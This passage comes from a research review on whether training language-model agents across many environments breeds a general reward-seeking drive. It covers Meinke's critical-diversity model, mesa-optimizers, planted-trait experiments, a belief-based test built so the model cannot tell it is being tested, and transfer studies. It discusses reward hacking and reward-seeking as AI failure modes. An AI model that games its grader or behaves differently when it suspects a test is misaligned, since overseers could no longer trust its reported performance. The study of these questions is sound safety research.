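However, the advantage has a ceiling if habits transfer at all. For very large *N* the ratio of the speeds approaches 0.2 / 0.02 = 10, and in the repository example no number of environments would let reward-seeking win from a starting share much below 1%. Without transfer there is no ceiling, so even a small amount of transfer, which might be hard to measure, makes a large difference at high doses.

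Meinke defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. He examines a case with a positive initial skill gap, in which reward-seeking reasoning transfers well and local skills hardly transfer at all. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. On a log-log plot of critical diversity against the reasoning's starting share, the boundary is roughly a straight line.

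The simplified equations could explain such a line. While *p* is small, the first equation implies that 1/*p* falls at a nearly constant rate, α(*g* − *h*), for a given skill gap. Without help from other environments, the local skill closes the gap in a fixed time. For reward-seeking to win, 1/*p* must fall from its starting value to about 2 within that time, so the required rate is roughly proportional to the starting value of 1/*p*. The rate grows roughly in proportion to *N*, so each tenfold drop in the starting share requires about ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the repository example with no transfer between habits, a starting share of 1% requires about 45 environments, 0.1% about 470 and 0.01% about 4,700.

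The model predicts an almost abrupt change at the critical number. Just below it, reward-seeking stays rare or fades, and just above it, most attempts use reward-seeking. Small transformers, a common type of neural network, have shown a comparable threshold between memorising cases and learning a general rule, although those experiments involved a change in a skill rather than a drive.

Meinke also simulated environments that differ from one another, as real ones do. Each environment was a point in a space, with less transfer between points that were further apart, and starting conditions and learnabilities varied randomly. He tried three arrangements of points, two in four dimensions and one in a hundred, with up to 10,000 environments. Critical diversity again rose as the starting share fell, with similar slopes in all three. Only the slopes are meaningful, because he rescaled each arrangement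 to bring the critical numbers into a convenient range. The result also depends on the assumption that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

### The model assumes more practice at higher doses

Meinke trains in all environments in parallel, so practice per environment stays fixed and total practice grows with the dose. Because he trains until nothing changes, only the ratio between the learning speeds affects whether the general pattern or the habit wins. Researchers who give matched agents the same total budget must divide each speed by *N*. Within one environment, the learning speeds at the three doses in the table are then 1, 0.25 and 0.20 for the general pattern, and 1, 0.08 and 0.02 for the habit.

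The ratio is unchanged, but everything in the broad agents now happens more slowly. Training may stop before reward-seeking has spread, even in an agent well above critical diversity. If an experiment finds no general drive at the top dose, researchers should check whether the share of reward-seeking was still rising when training ended.

### When diversity would not help the general pattern

If local habits transfer as well as the general pattern does, adding environments speeds up both equally and does not change the starting share the general pattern needs. This might happen with sixteen similar web shops, because a search routine learned in one works in the next. If habits carry over a little but reasoning about reward stays tied to the environments where the agent learned it, adding environments favours the habits. For example, an agent might reason about its score only where the task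 mentions one.

Diversity can also work against reward-seeking. When attempts that reason about reward earn less than other attempts, the first equation turns negative, and transfer makes this reasoning disappear faster. This could happen if the agent misjudges what the grader rewards or if training penalises long reasoning. Meinke sets both cases aside by assuming a sufficiently intelligent model and a reward it can infer, and by ignoring length penalties.

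The pattern must also occur at least occasionally during training. The equations describe averages over infinitely many attempts, but an actual run has a limited number. In a run of about a million episodes, a line of reasoning that appears once in ten million attempts has only about a one in ten chance of appearing. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without learning reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Pretraining may matter more than any feature of the environments, since a language model pretrained on text about graders and rewards is more likely to reason about them from the start.

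### Objections about cost, skill and separate branches

One reader of the post wanted the model to account for the effort of acquiring each skill. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, an agent could rely on reward-seeking instead of learning many local skills, and reward-seeking should then win even from a tiny starting share. But reward-seeking may depend on local skill. An agent that wants its code to pass still has to know how to fix code, and once it knows that, the extra reasoning about reward may not be worthwhile.

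An older model does include a cost. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training will produce a learned algorithm that itself searches for good actions, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Training has a total amount of optimisation power *P*. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on finding an algorithm that does an amount *x* of searching in each environment, and spread the rest over *N* environments as specific tuning. Each environment then benefits from

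*x* + (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

For example, let *P* be 1,000, and suppose that an algorithm capable of 50 units of searching uses 600 of it. With one environment, pure tuning gives 1,000 and the searching algorithm gives 50 + 400 = 450. With 16 environments, tuning gives 62.5 and searching gives 75. With 256, tuning gives about 4 and searching about 52. Searching becomes the better choice above *f*(*x*) / *x* = 12 environments. Here too there is a critical diversity, even with a fixed total budget, because tuning uses up budget in every environment while the search algorithm has to be found only once.

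The result depends on an assumption that Hubinger and colleagues state in a footnote, which is that the amount of optimisation needed to find the search algorithm doesn't rise with the number of environments. If it rose in proportion to *N*, the advantage of searching would no longer grow with diversity. General search also doesn't require a single drive. An agent could use one general method of planning to win Sokoban, please shoppers and repair code, and have a separate aim in each.

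Another reader similarly argues against treating generality as a sign of reward-seeking, because arithmetic probably generalises very well across environments and isn't a motive. In Meinke's model, anything that raises the reward and transfers better than local habits will spread, so the equations would be the same if "reward-seeking" were replaced by "checks its arithmetic". This is probably the most serious difficulty in inferring a unified drive from a dose-response curve, because careful reasoning would produce the same curve, and so might a set of exploits that a model learns from many flawed environments.

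In the model, nothing learned in one kind of attempt improves the other. Meinke considers this unrealistic. He suggests that local skills might also help attempts that reason about reward, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, so his assumption is cautious on this point. But reasoning about reward could also help build local skills. An agent might work out a good strategy by reasoning about the grader, repeat it until it becomes routine, and then stop reasoning. The agent would then form a new habit each time, and the general pattern would be only a temporary aid.

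### Proposed experiments

Meinke proposes testing the details of his model by building model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a trait to study it, and measuring the quantities in his equations directly. He thinks checking his model against existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult, because nobody could isolate its individual assumptions there.

The researchers would first need a language model and a set of environments, in many of which the model does better when it reasons about reward. They could create this difference by fine-tuning the model or adjusting the environments. They would then train the model on examples of reward-seeking reasoning so that it reasons this way more often from the start, because finding the pattern by chance might take as much reinforcement learning as a commercial model gets.

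Next they would train copies of the model on each environment separately. If the equations are roughly right, the share of reward-seeking should follow an S-shaped curve and rise faster when the skill gap is larger. Testing each copy on the other environments would show whether the reward-seeking skill transfers better than local habits, which is the assumption the model depends on most. Finally, they would train copies on increasingly large subsets of the environments to see whether reward-seeking can take over from a smaller planted share.

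The last step is a dose-response experiment on goals. To find the smallest planted share that reward-seeking needs, researchers would have to vary both the number of environments and the planted share, for instance 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments with shares of 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.3%. Three random seeds for each combination would make 48 runs. The simplified model predicts that each fourfold increase in environments cuts the share needed by up to a factor of four, and by less if habits transfer. If the share needed stayed the same as environments were added, that would count against the whole argument from diversity, provided that training had run long enough.

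Such an experiment could confirm the dynamics without showing that they matter in practice. The researchers would have chosen environments that reinforce reward-seeking, so the results couldn't show how often the environments that companies use do the same. A planted pattern may also be easier to strengthen or remove than one that arises naturally.

The proposal also needs a way to recognise reward-seeking, which a model's written reasoning may not reveal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, including Meinke, have since developed a behavioural measure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that give it one belief or another about what the grader prefers, then check whether its behaviour differs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a fuller account, explains that the test prompt therefore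 contains no stated conflict that could alert the model to the test. The researchers aim to track how strongly models show the drive as reinforcement learning continues, and they expect it to increase. Testing Meinke's prediction would still require matched agents.

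## How does transfer grow as agents train on more environments?

Two research teams have come closest to a dose-response study by training matched copies of a language model on larger and larger sets of environments, though they aimed to improve reasoning and did not study motives. In both experiments, copies trained on more environments did better on a shared test. Studies with only one or two doses have more mixed results, and in some of them training in one environment made an agent worse in others.

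### The two longest series

Zeng and colleagues trained copies of four starting models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments. For all four, training on more environments consistently gave better results on the 50 held-out environments.

The amount of training data can't explain the result, because a single environment such as multiplication can produce endless new problems, and all the copies trained in the same way. Zeng and colleagues also raised the difficulty during their main experiment, so even the copy trained only on multiplication kept meeting problems it sometimes got wrong. It still did worse on the held-out environments than copies trained on a wider variety. When they instead kept the problems easy, a model trained on sorting or multiplication alone soon solved nearly all of them and stopped learning.

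The difficulty schedule also affects transfer, separately from the dose. Zeng and colleagues also trained copies on all 256 environments with difficulty spread evenly over a fixed range. These copies consistently did worse than the adaptive copies, even though the range covered every level the adaptive copies had reached. Two agents with the same dose can therefore transfer differently, which makes it harder to compare studies that set difficulty in different ways.

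Zeng and colleagues built only one chain of environment sets and report no repeat runs. The last increase in the curve is the most doubtful, because the training environments that most obviously resemble held-out ones, such as CountdownEqual, are all in the set of 256 but not in the set of 16. Some of that increase may come from familiarity with the test.

Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks. They tested the copies on Bootcamp-Eval, which has 9,232 problems of 118 types, from ciphers and word puzzles to natural science, and describe the rise in score from 8 to 512 tasks as near-linear. The copy trained on 512 tasks scored higher than those trained on 8, although it had far less practice on each task. Each training update used eight answers to each of 128 problems, so a full run of 500 updates used about half a million answers,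 or roughly 1,000 per task for the 512-task copy. The 8-task copies had roughly 38,000 per task, even though Li and colleagues stopped their runs at update 300.

A straight line here could mean that the score rises by a fixed amount per task, or by a fixed amount each time the number of tasks quadruples. In the first case, about three-quarters of the gain comes between 128 and 512 tasks, and doubling the set again to 1,024 would roughly double the total gain. In the second case, only a third of the gain comes between 128 and 512 tasks, and doubling the set again would add only about a sixth to the total gain.

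Overlap between training and test tasks would also produce a fixed gain per task, and Li and colleagues allowed the two to share categories. If all 118 types of test problem were also among the 704 tasks from which the researchers drew the training sets, a random set of 8 would contain one or two of them, a set of 32 about five, a set of 128 about 21, and a set of 512 about 86. A model that learned only the tasks it practised would then improve on the test in proportion to the size of its training set. Zeng and colleagues criticise the study on this point, and their own results are better evidence that diversity helps with unseen tasks.

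Li and colleagues found three tasks on which the model made no progress when it trained on each task alone. When it trained on the mixture of 512, its scores on these tasks stayed low for about 300 updates and then rose markedly. The tasks were apparently part of the mixture, so this is not transfer to new tasks. But it suggests that practice on other tasks can make a task learnable, and that the change can be fairly sudden.

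### How far the gains reach

Li and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on all 1,000-plus of their tasks. Its score on Bootcamp-Eval nearly doubled, from 24.4 to 46.9, while its average on nine established tests of logic, knowledge, mathematics and programming rose from 42.3 to 43.0. Scores changed little even on two of those tests that had supplied ideas for the training tasks, rising from 19.4 to 20.3 on BBEH and falling from 60.7 to 60.1 on KOR-Bench.

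A gain of 22.5 points on Bootcamp-Eval and 0.7 on the outside tests looks like a locally bounded rise, in which diversity helps only on tasks similar to the training environments. However, transfer also seems to depend on the starting model. The same training raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had already learned to write out long chains of reasoning, by 24.2 points on Bootcamp-Eval and 4.4 on the outside tests.

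Li and colleagues also tried a version of the Qwen model that first imitated worked solutions, most of them to the same tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised its average on outside tests by a further 8.6 points, while its Bootcamp-Eval score fell from 61.1 to 59.5. Nearly half of the outside gain came from one science test, GPQA, where imitation had lowered the score well below its starting point. Broad practice may transfer better in a model that already reasons at length, but part of this gain only reversed the loss from imitation.

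Zeng and colleagues also found gains of a few points on outside tests. They trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 of their environments for about 1,100 chip-hours, and its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Another copy that continued its original training, on a fixed collection of problems, gained 0.49 points in 3,600 chip-hours. Training on the new environments therefore produced a much larger gain with less compute, but this comparison has only one dose, so it can't show how the gain depends on the number of environments.

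### Training in a single environment

The problems in these two series each take a single answer. Agents that act over many steps have so far trained on far fewer environments, and the evidence about them comes mostly from the bottom of the curve. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* is the fullest source. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 in one of five environments and tested each copy in all five. SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows instructions. The table shows how the scores of the model with 7 billion weights changed, in points out of 100, according to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*

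| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, copies of this model gained 41.5 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, with 3 billion weights, the figures were 50.7 and 3.3. Across both models, 12 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments fell.

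The researchers traced some of these changes to particular habits. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the 7-billion-parameter model came to depend on that list. In WebShop, which provides no such list, it failed to choose valid actions, and its score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on SearchQA improved how the model searched in WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar, while the copy trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. But a copy trained in ALFWorld got stuck in SearchQA, where it repeated almost the same query and received the same results.

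These patterns depend on the model as well as the environments. Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score by 18.3 points but raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4. Researchers who test only one starting model could easily mistake an effect specific to that model for a general fact about which environments transfer.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* found worse transfer using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments. It trained each copy of the model in one environment, repeated every run with three random seeds, and averaged the results of the last four checkpoints. In 16 of 18 comparisons in unfamiliar environments, the trained copies did worse than the starting model. For example, training in WebShop cut success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%.

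Some of these losses are probably forgetting rather than a failure to transfer. The original Llama model hardly ever succeeded in WebShop, so the researchers trained it there for 20 updates before the experiment. That raised its success rate to 34.4%, and later training in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut it to about 15%. The model may have lost what it had only recently learned.

The same researchers trained another starting model to imitate examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and the laboratory simulator SciWorld. In this small-scale test, later training then did less damage to skills that the examples covered but more to Sokoban, which they left out. Without the imitation stage, success in Sokoban barely changed after WebShop training, from 12.5% to 12.8%. With it, success fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

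Adding a second environment doesn't reliably help. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3 in WebShop after training in TextCraft, but 23.0 after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI. Order also mattered, since copies trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat copies trained in the reverse order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10.0 in ALFWorld. These differences are several times the average gain from a single environment, so a curve drawn through the results for one and two environments would mostly reflect which environments were chosen and in what order. The researchers also trained copies on all five environments together, but that left no environment for testing transfer.

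Variety within one environment can also improve transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* added irrelevant details to what the agent saw in about half of its training attempts, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a monitor in the household. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. When copies of the imitation-trained model trained in WebShop, the added details raised their total success in the other three environments by 33.4%. Their success in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the details and 17.0% without them, compared with 21.9% for the starting model. The improvements were smaller for training in ALFWorld (7.0%) and Sokoban (5.7%). The researchers suggest that the irrelevant details make agents search for relevant information and rely less on patterns peculiar to one domain.

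### More kinds of problem, same number of problems

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang et al., 2026) compared one environment with four while holding the number of problems at 20,000. In the single environment, induction, the model writes a program from a description and examples. The four-environment set contained 5,000 induction problems and 5,000 each of three other kinds. In deduction the model predicts a program's output, in abduction it finds an input that gives a known output, and in fuzzing it looks for an input that makes a program fail a test.

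The starting model was Qwen3-8B Base. The copy trained on four environments did significantly better on mathematics tests, which neither copy had trained for. On programming problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed in a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Only the copy trained on fewer environments overfitted to easy problems.

Sancaktar and colleagues separately compared training on 25,000 and 81,000 real programming problems, and found that gains levelled off early in both cases. So adding more problems of the same kind helped little, while adding new kinds helped even when the number of problems stayed the same. That fits Zeng and colleagues' argument that variety matters more than volume. But the narrow copy was trained only on induction problems, so the comparison can't show whether variety itself helped or just one of the kinds of problem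 that copy missed. For example, practice at predicting what a program will do may be good preparation for arithmetic.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the curve with the clearest bend. The researchers used language models to write 191 small programs that imitate services such as an online shop's order system. Each has its own database, rules and around 18 tools for looking up or changing information. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B on subsets of these environments and tested them on two established benchmarks of tool use. Scores rose fastest between 0 and 20 environments, then kept rising more slowly. With all 140 training environments, the model's score rose from 25.4 to 34.9 on one benchmark and from 55.3 to 66.7 on the other.

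This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because the copies learned by imitating a larger model's attempts. Song and colleagues also drew the subsets from one collection of about 9,000 attempts, so copies trained on more environments would normally have seen more examples too. The steep early gain is the difference between an untrained model and one that had seen perhaps 1,300 worked examples of tool use. Some of that gain may come from learning the format, which 20 environments could teach about as well as 140.

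Song and colleagues checked whether similarity to the test explained the gains. They ranked the training environments by how closely their descriptions matched those in one benchmark, then trained one copy of the model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both copies clearly beat the starting model and scored about the same, so the gains didn't require similar descriptions. But every environment involved calling tools in much the same way, so the actions in the test were still similar to those in training.

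Transfer doesn't always keep rising with more environments. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, it fell at higher doses. Nvidia trained its model Nemotron 3 Super jointly on 21 environments, but that run alone can't show how transfer changes with dose. Measuring the change would also require training copies of the same starting model on fewer environments.

### Earlier experiments with games

Such experiments have a longer history with game-playing agents and test many more doses. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. Eight agents had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an effectively unlimited supply. All had the same total amount of play, so agents with more levels practised each one less. Success on new levels rose gradually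 with the number of training levels, but even agents with 16,000 levels did noticeably better on familiar ones. In the later Procgen experiments, agents in many games eventually did better on their training levels too as the number of levels grew. Both series vary levels within one game, and an agent can score well in them while pursuing a different aim, since later researchers found CoinRun agents that ignore the coin.

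DeepMind went much further with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own games, such as hiding from other players or placing one object near another. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Training kept selecting tasks suited to each agent's current ability. The final agents made some progress on nearly every held-out task that a person could do, including hand-designed games, and often experimented until they reached a rewarding state. This is perhaps the strongest example of broad transfer from diverse training. However, it comes from one very large dose rather than a series of matched agents trained at different doses, and every agent received a description of its goal along with what it saw. A later DeepMind project, AdA, also varied the size of the network.

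### The shape so far

For language models, transfer seems to start near zero. Training on one environment raises scores in others by a few points on average, and often lowers them. Transfer usually increases over tens and hundreds of environments, but studies disagree about what happens with the most environments. Li and colleagues found an almost straight rise, Song and colleagues a slowing one, and Zhu and colleagues a fall. Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement. Overlap between the training environments and the test would make Li and colleagues' curve straighter, and extra examples would make the early part of Song and colleagues' curve steeper. Zhu and colleagues may have trained too little on some environments.

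No study has found a sudden jump in average transfer, but the doses tested are too far apart to rule one out. Suppose transfer stayed flat up to 50 environments and then jumped, as it might if Meinke's critical diversity lay there. Zeng and colleagues would see a low score at 16 environments and a high one at 256, just as they would if transfer rose steadily. Testing 32, 64 and 128 environments would help distinguish a jump from a steady rise.

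Averaging can also hide a jump. If a model suddenly became able to do each of 118 types of task, but at a different dose for each, its average score would rise smoothly. In the three tasks that Li and colleagues singled out, performance improved abruptly during training while the overall trend looked almost straight. Researchers would therefore need to plot a separate curve for each held-out environment, with enough problems in each to see the curve's shape. Zeng and colleagues have only 50 problems per environment, which is probably enough to show a large jump but not a small one.

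All of these curves measure skill, not goals. In the sorting environment of Zeng and colleagues, the prompt contains a list of numbers, asks for them in ascending order and specifies the form of the answer, so the model doesn't have to find out what counts as success. The grading program also gives partial credit, which the prompt doesn't mention. If *x* of the *N* numbers are in the right place, the reward is (*x*/*N*)<sup>10</sup>. But only a fully sorted list earns full marks, so a model that wants the highest score and a model that has simply learned to carry out such requests should give the same answer.

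Failures are ambiguous for a similar reason. The agent that depended on BabyAI's list of actions may have had no general drive to succeed, or it may have had one but lacked the skill to pursue it in a shop. A task like the greenhouse could help distinguish these explanations. Zeng and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could retrain the same series of copies and test them on such a task.

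## When do learners switch suddenly from memorised cases to a general rule?

The language-model experiments test too few doses to show whether transfer ever improves suddenly. Small neural networks take much less compute to train, so researchers can try many more doses on them. Psychologists have also run similar experiments on animals for decades. Some of these learners switch abruptly from memorised cases to a general rule, and others improve a little with each increase in variety.

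### A threshold in small transformers

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) report the clearest known threshold in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers on problems of the form *y* = *w* · *x* + ε, where *x* is the input, *y* is the output, *w* is a hidden list of eight numbers, and ε is random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 input-output pairs produced by the same *w* and predicts each output from the pairs before it. To predict well, it has to work out *w* from those pairs alone, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

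Each list *w* is one task, and the dose is the number of tasks, *M*, which ran up to about a million. Raventós and colleagues drew the *M* lists from a bell curve and reused them throughout training with fresh inputs and noise. Every transformer trained on 128 million sequences in total, so one with 64 tasks had about two million sequences per task and one with 32,768 tasks had about 3,900. They tested the transformers on new lists from the same bell curve.

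The problem is simple enough that the best possible answers are known. If the *M* training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate is an average of the known lists,

*ŵ* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>*, with *p<sub>i</sub>* ∝ exp( −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*y<sub>j</sub>* − *w<sub>i</sub>* · *x<sub>j</sub>*)² / 2σ² ).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and a known list gets more weight the better it fits the examples so far. If *w* can be anything the bell curve produces, the best estimate is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

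*ŵ* = (*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + σ²*I*)<sup>−1</sup> *X*<sup>T</sup>*y*,

where *X* and *y* contain the inputs and outputs so far and *I* is the identity matrix. This formula makes no use of the training tasks.

The two solutions can give very different answers on a new task. Suppose *w* is a single number, the training tasks are *w* = 1 and *w* = 3, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. A new task has *w* = 2.2, and in each of fifteen examples, an input of 1 gives an output of 2.2. The memorising solution puts almost all its weight on the nearer training task, *w* = 3, and predicts 3.00. Ridge regression predicts 2.16. More examples like these would increase the memorising solution's weight on *w* = 3.

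With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising solution, doing very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks they moved smoothly towards ridge regression, and with enough tasks they solved new ones about as well as possible. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold between the two solutions by giving each transformer two or four times as many sequences without adding tasks. The extra sequences moved the predictions further from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. They infer that the smooth change would become a sudden switch if the number of sequences per task were unlimited.

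Testing only one training budget would therefore have shown a gradual curve and missed the threshold. It would be worth training agents at two budgets for every dose and looking for the dose at which extra training begins to help transfer instead of hurting it.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was still memorising, only less precisely, as the tasks became too many to store exactly. They compared it with a blurred version of the memorising solution, in which each known list is replaced by a small range of similar lists. The transformer did better, even when the blur was set to the amount that worked best on new tasks. Transformers above the threshold also did worse on their training tasks than the memorising solution would have done, so they learned the general rule although it was not the best way to lower the training error.

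The threshold number of tasks varies with the setup. A smaller transformer switched to the general rule somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Doubling the length of *w* from 8 to 16 and again to 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it, though the transformers then performed worse.

### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found that running out of memory is not what makes a one-layer transformer switch from memorising to finding a general rule.

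Nguyen and Reddy created *K* items, each a list of random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. Each sequence contains 100 labelled items, followed by one of them again without its label, which the network must predict. The network can recall the label from training or copy it from earlier in the sequence. To measure copying, they used items that had not appeared in training. To measure memory, they used training items but left the labelled copy out of the sequence.

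The network only memorised when trained on far fewer than about 10,000 items, and only copied when trained on far more. The switch was sharp and happened before the network ran out of capacity to memorise. In separate experiments, the part that memorises could eventually learn sets of 500 to 50,000 items.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch as a race between two largely independent circuits. One memorises labels, and the other finds the matching item and copies its label. Both reduce the same error, so whichever forms first removes most of the error that would have trained the other. The time needed to memorise grows roughly as *K*<sup>0.7</sup>, where *K* is the number of items, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The time needed to learn copying does not grow with *K*, so above some *K* the copying circuit forms first.

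The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with sequence length. The time needed to learn copying is proportional to the length, so the threshold should grow as the length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured power was 1.41. The capacity explanation makes no such prediction, although Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other networks. Meinke's critical diversity for reward-seeking also comes from a race, but there adding environments speeds up learning of the general pattern, whereas here adding items slows down memorising.

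Near the threshold, luck determines whether a network learns to copy. The time it takes to learn copying depends exponentially on one of the network's random starting values, so small differences in that value have large effects. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did. If half of such runs score 100% on new items and half score 50% (chance), the 75% average looks like partial learning, even though no network has partly learned the rule. A dose-response plot should therefore show each run separately, at least near any suspected jump.

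When Nguyen and Reddy made every sequence contain exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly and many more runs never learned to copy. Without this balancing, one label is usually slightly more common in a sequence, and the item the network must classify is slightly more likely to have that label. This weak clue makes the sequence useful to the network early in training. Two sets of environments of the same size could similarly differ in how readily agents learn a general strategy, if one set rewards early, imperfect steps towards it and the other doesn't.

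### The general rule can fade

In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the transformers that ended up memorising first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Nguyen and Reddy saw copying appear and later disappear in some long runs where they penalised large weights more heavily in the copying circuit than in the memorising one. The network continued to memorise slowly after copying had become dominant, until it no longer needed to copy.

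Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, account for both the threshold and the fading with one trade-off. They treat a network's predictions as a weighted mixture of a memorising solution and a general one. After *n* steps of training on *M* tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η(*n*, *M*) = γ *n*<sup>1−α</sup> Δ*L*(*M*) − *C*(*M*).

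Δ*L* is how much better the memorising solution fits the training data, and *C* is a penalty for its extra complexity, since it has to store every task. The researchers estimated complexity by running file-compression programs on the code and data each solution needs. They fitted the constants α and γ, and a third constant inside *C*, to the networks' behaviour.

Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network prefers the simpler general solution. As *n* grows the better fit counts for more, and memorising takes over when η reaches zero, at

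*n*\* = [ *C*(*M*) / (γ Δ*L*(*M*)) ]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>.

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of *C* to Δ*L* would make the general solution last four times as long. The measured time to the takeover does grow faster than the number of tasks, so with many tasks the general solution may still be in place when training ends. The formula closely predicted networks' outputs on the regression problem, a version of the labelled items, and a problem that involved guessing the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws.

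Wurgaft and colleagues use this account to dispute part of the original one. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to the general solution, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in the urn problem, even with many tasks. On their account, the threshold seen in any experiment depends partly on when training stopped.

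The evidence doesn't settle whether the general solution lasts as training continues. Raventós and colleagues extended their runs with the smaller transformer to two million steps and saw no reversal above the threshold, but a slow enough drift would not have shown up. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves allow that the general solution could last indefinitely when there are so many tasks that the two solutions give nearly the same answers. A study that reports a switch at fifty environments should also report how long the agents trained and test copies saved at several stages. In both studies, networks with more capacity tended to memorise at higher numbers of tasks, so a threshold measured in a small model may be too low for a large one.

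### The spread of the tasks matters as well as the number

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from their spread, since even a million tasks can all be alike. They used a similar regression problem, but each *w* was a direction in ten-dimensional space. All the training directions lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, forming a cap on a sphere. They drew a new direction for every sequence, so the number of tasks was effectively unlimited and only the width of the cap varied.

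Researchers trained twelve transformers on tasks from caps of a sphere, ranging from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° solved new tasks inside their cap but did worse outside it. Those trained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well in every direction, including those nearly opposite the centre of the cap. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the switch moved to about 135°.

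In ten dimensions, a training cap of 120° covers about 94% of all directions, because most directions lie close to the sphere's equator. Even so, a test direction 175° from the cap's centre was 55° from the nearest training direction, so it was not a close copy of anything in training. The switch also stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere, which suggests that angular distance matters more than the share of directions covered.

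The switch was also not all-or-nothing. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more already had some success outside them, and did better there than the best possible predictor that assumes every task lies inside the cap. That predictor can only choose the nearest task inside the cap.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers, varying the cap width and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). The results fell into three regions. In the first, the transformers memorised their tasks and failed on all others. In the second, a locally bounded rise, they solved new tasks only within the training range. In the third, they solved tasks everywhere. With a narrow cap, adding tasks can move a transformer into the second region but not the third, since even an unlimited supply didn't help it outside the cap. A dose-response experiment that adds more environments of familiar kinds could stall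 in the same way, and an observer who tested only on familiar kinds would conclude that it had succeeded.

Even the widest cap covers only linear problems, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Goddard and colleagues found similar switches when they trained on some nonlinear problems, but they note that other researchers saw transformers fail when the relation between inputs and outputs changed between training and test. An agent trained on code, shops and box puzzles faces something closer to that change in the greenhouse. The threshold is therefore good evidence that transfer can appear suddenly within a family of tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks with a new structure.

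Training on more tasks can also increase error. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on regression problems. When test tasks resemble the common kinds of training task, the error falls steadily as the number of training tasks grows. When the two match poorly, the error can fall and rise, or even rise throughout. Such a mismatch is one possible reason for the drop in transfer that Zhu and colleagues saw with their largest sets of environments.

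### Pigeons, monkeys and fish

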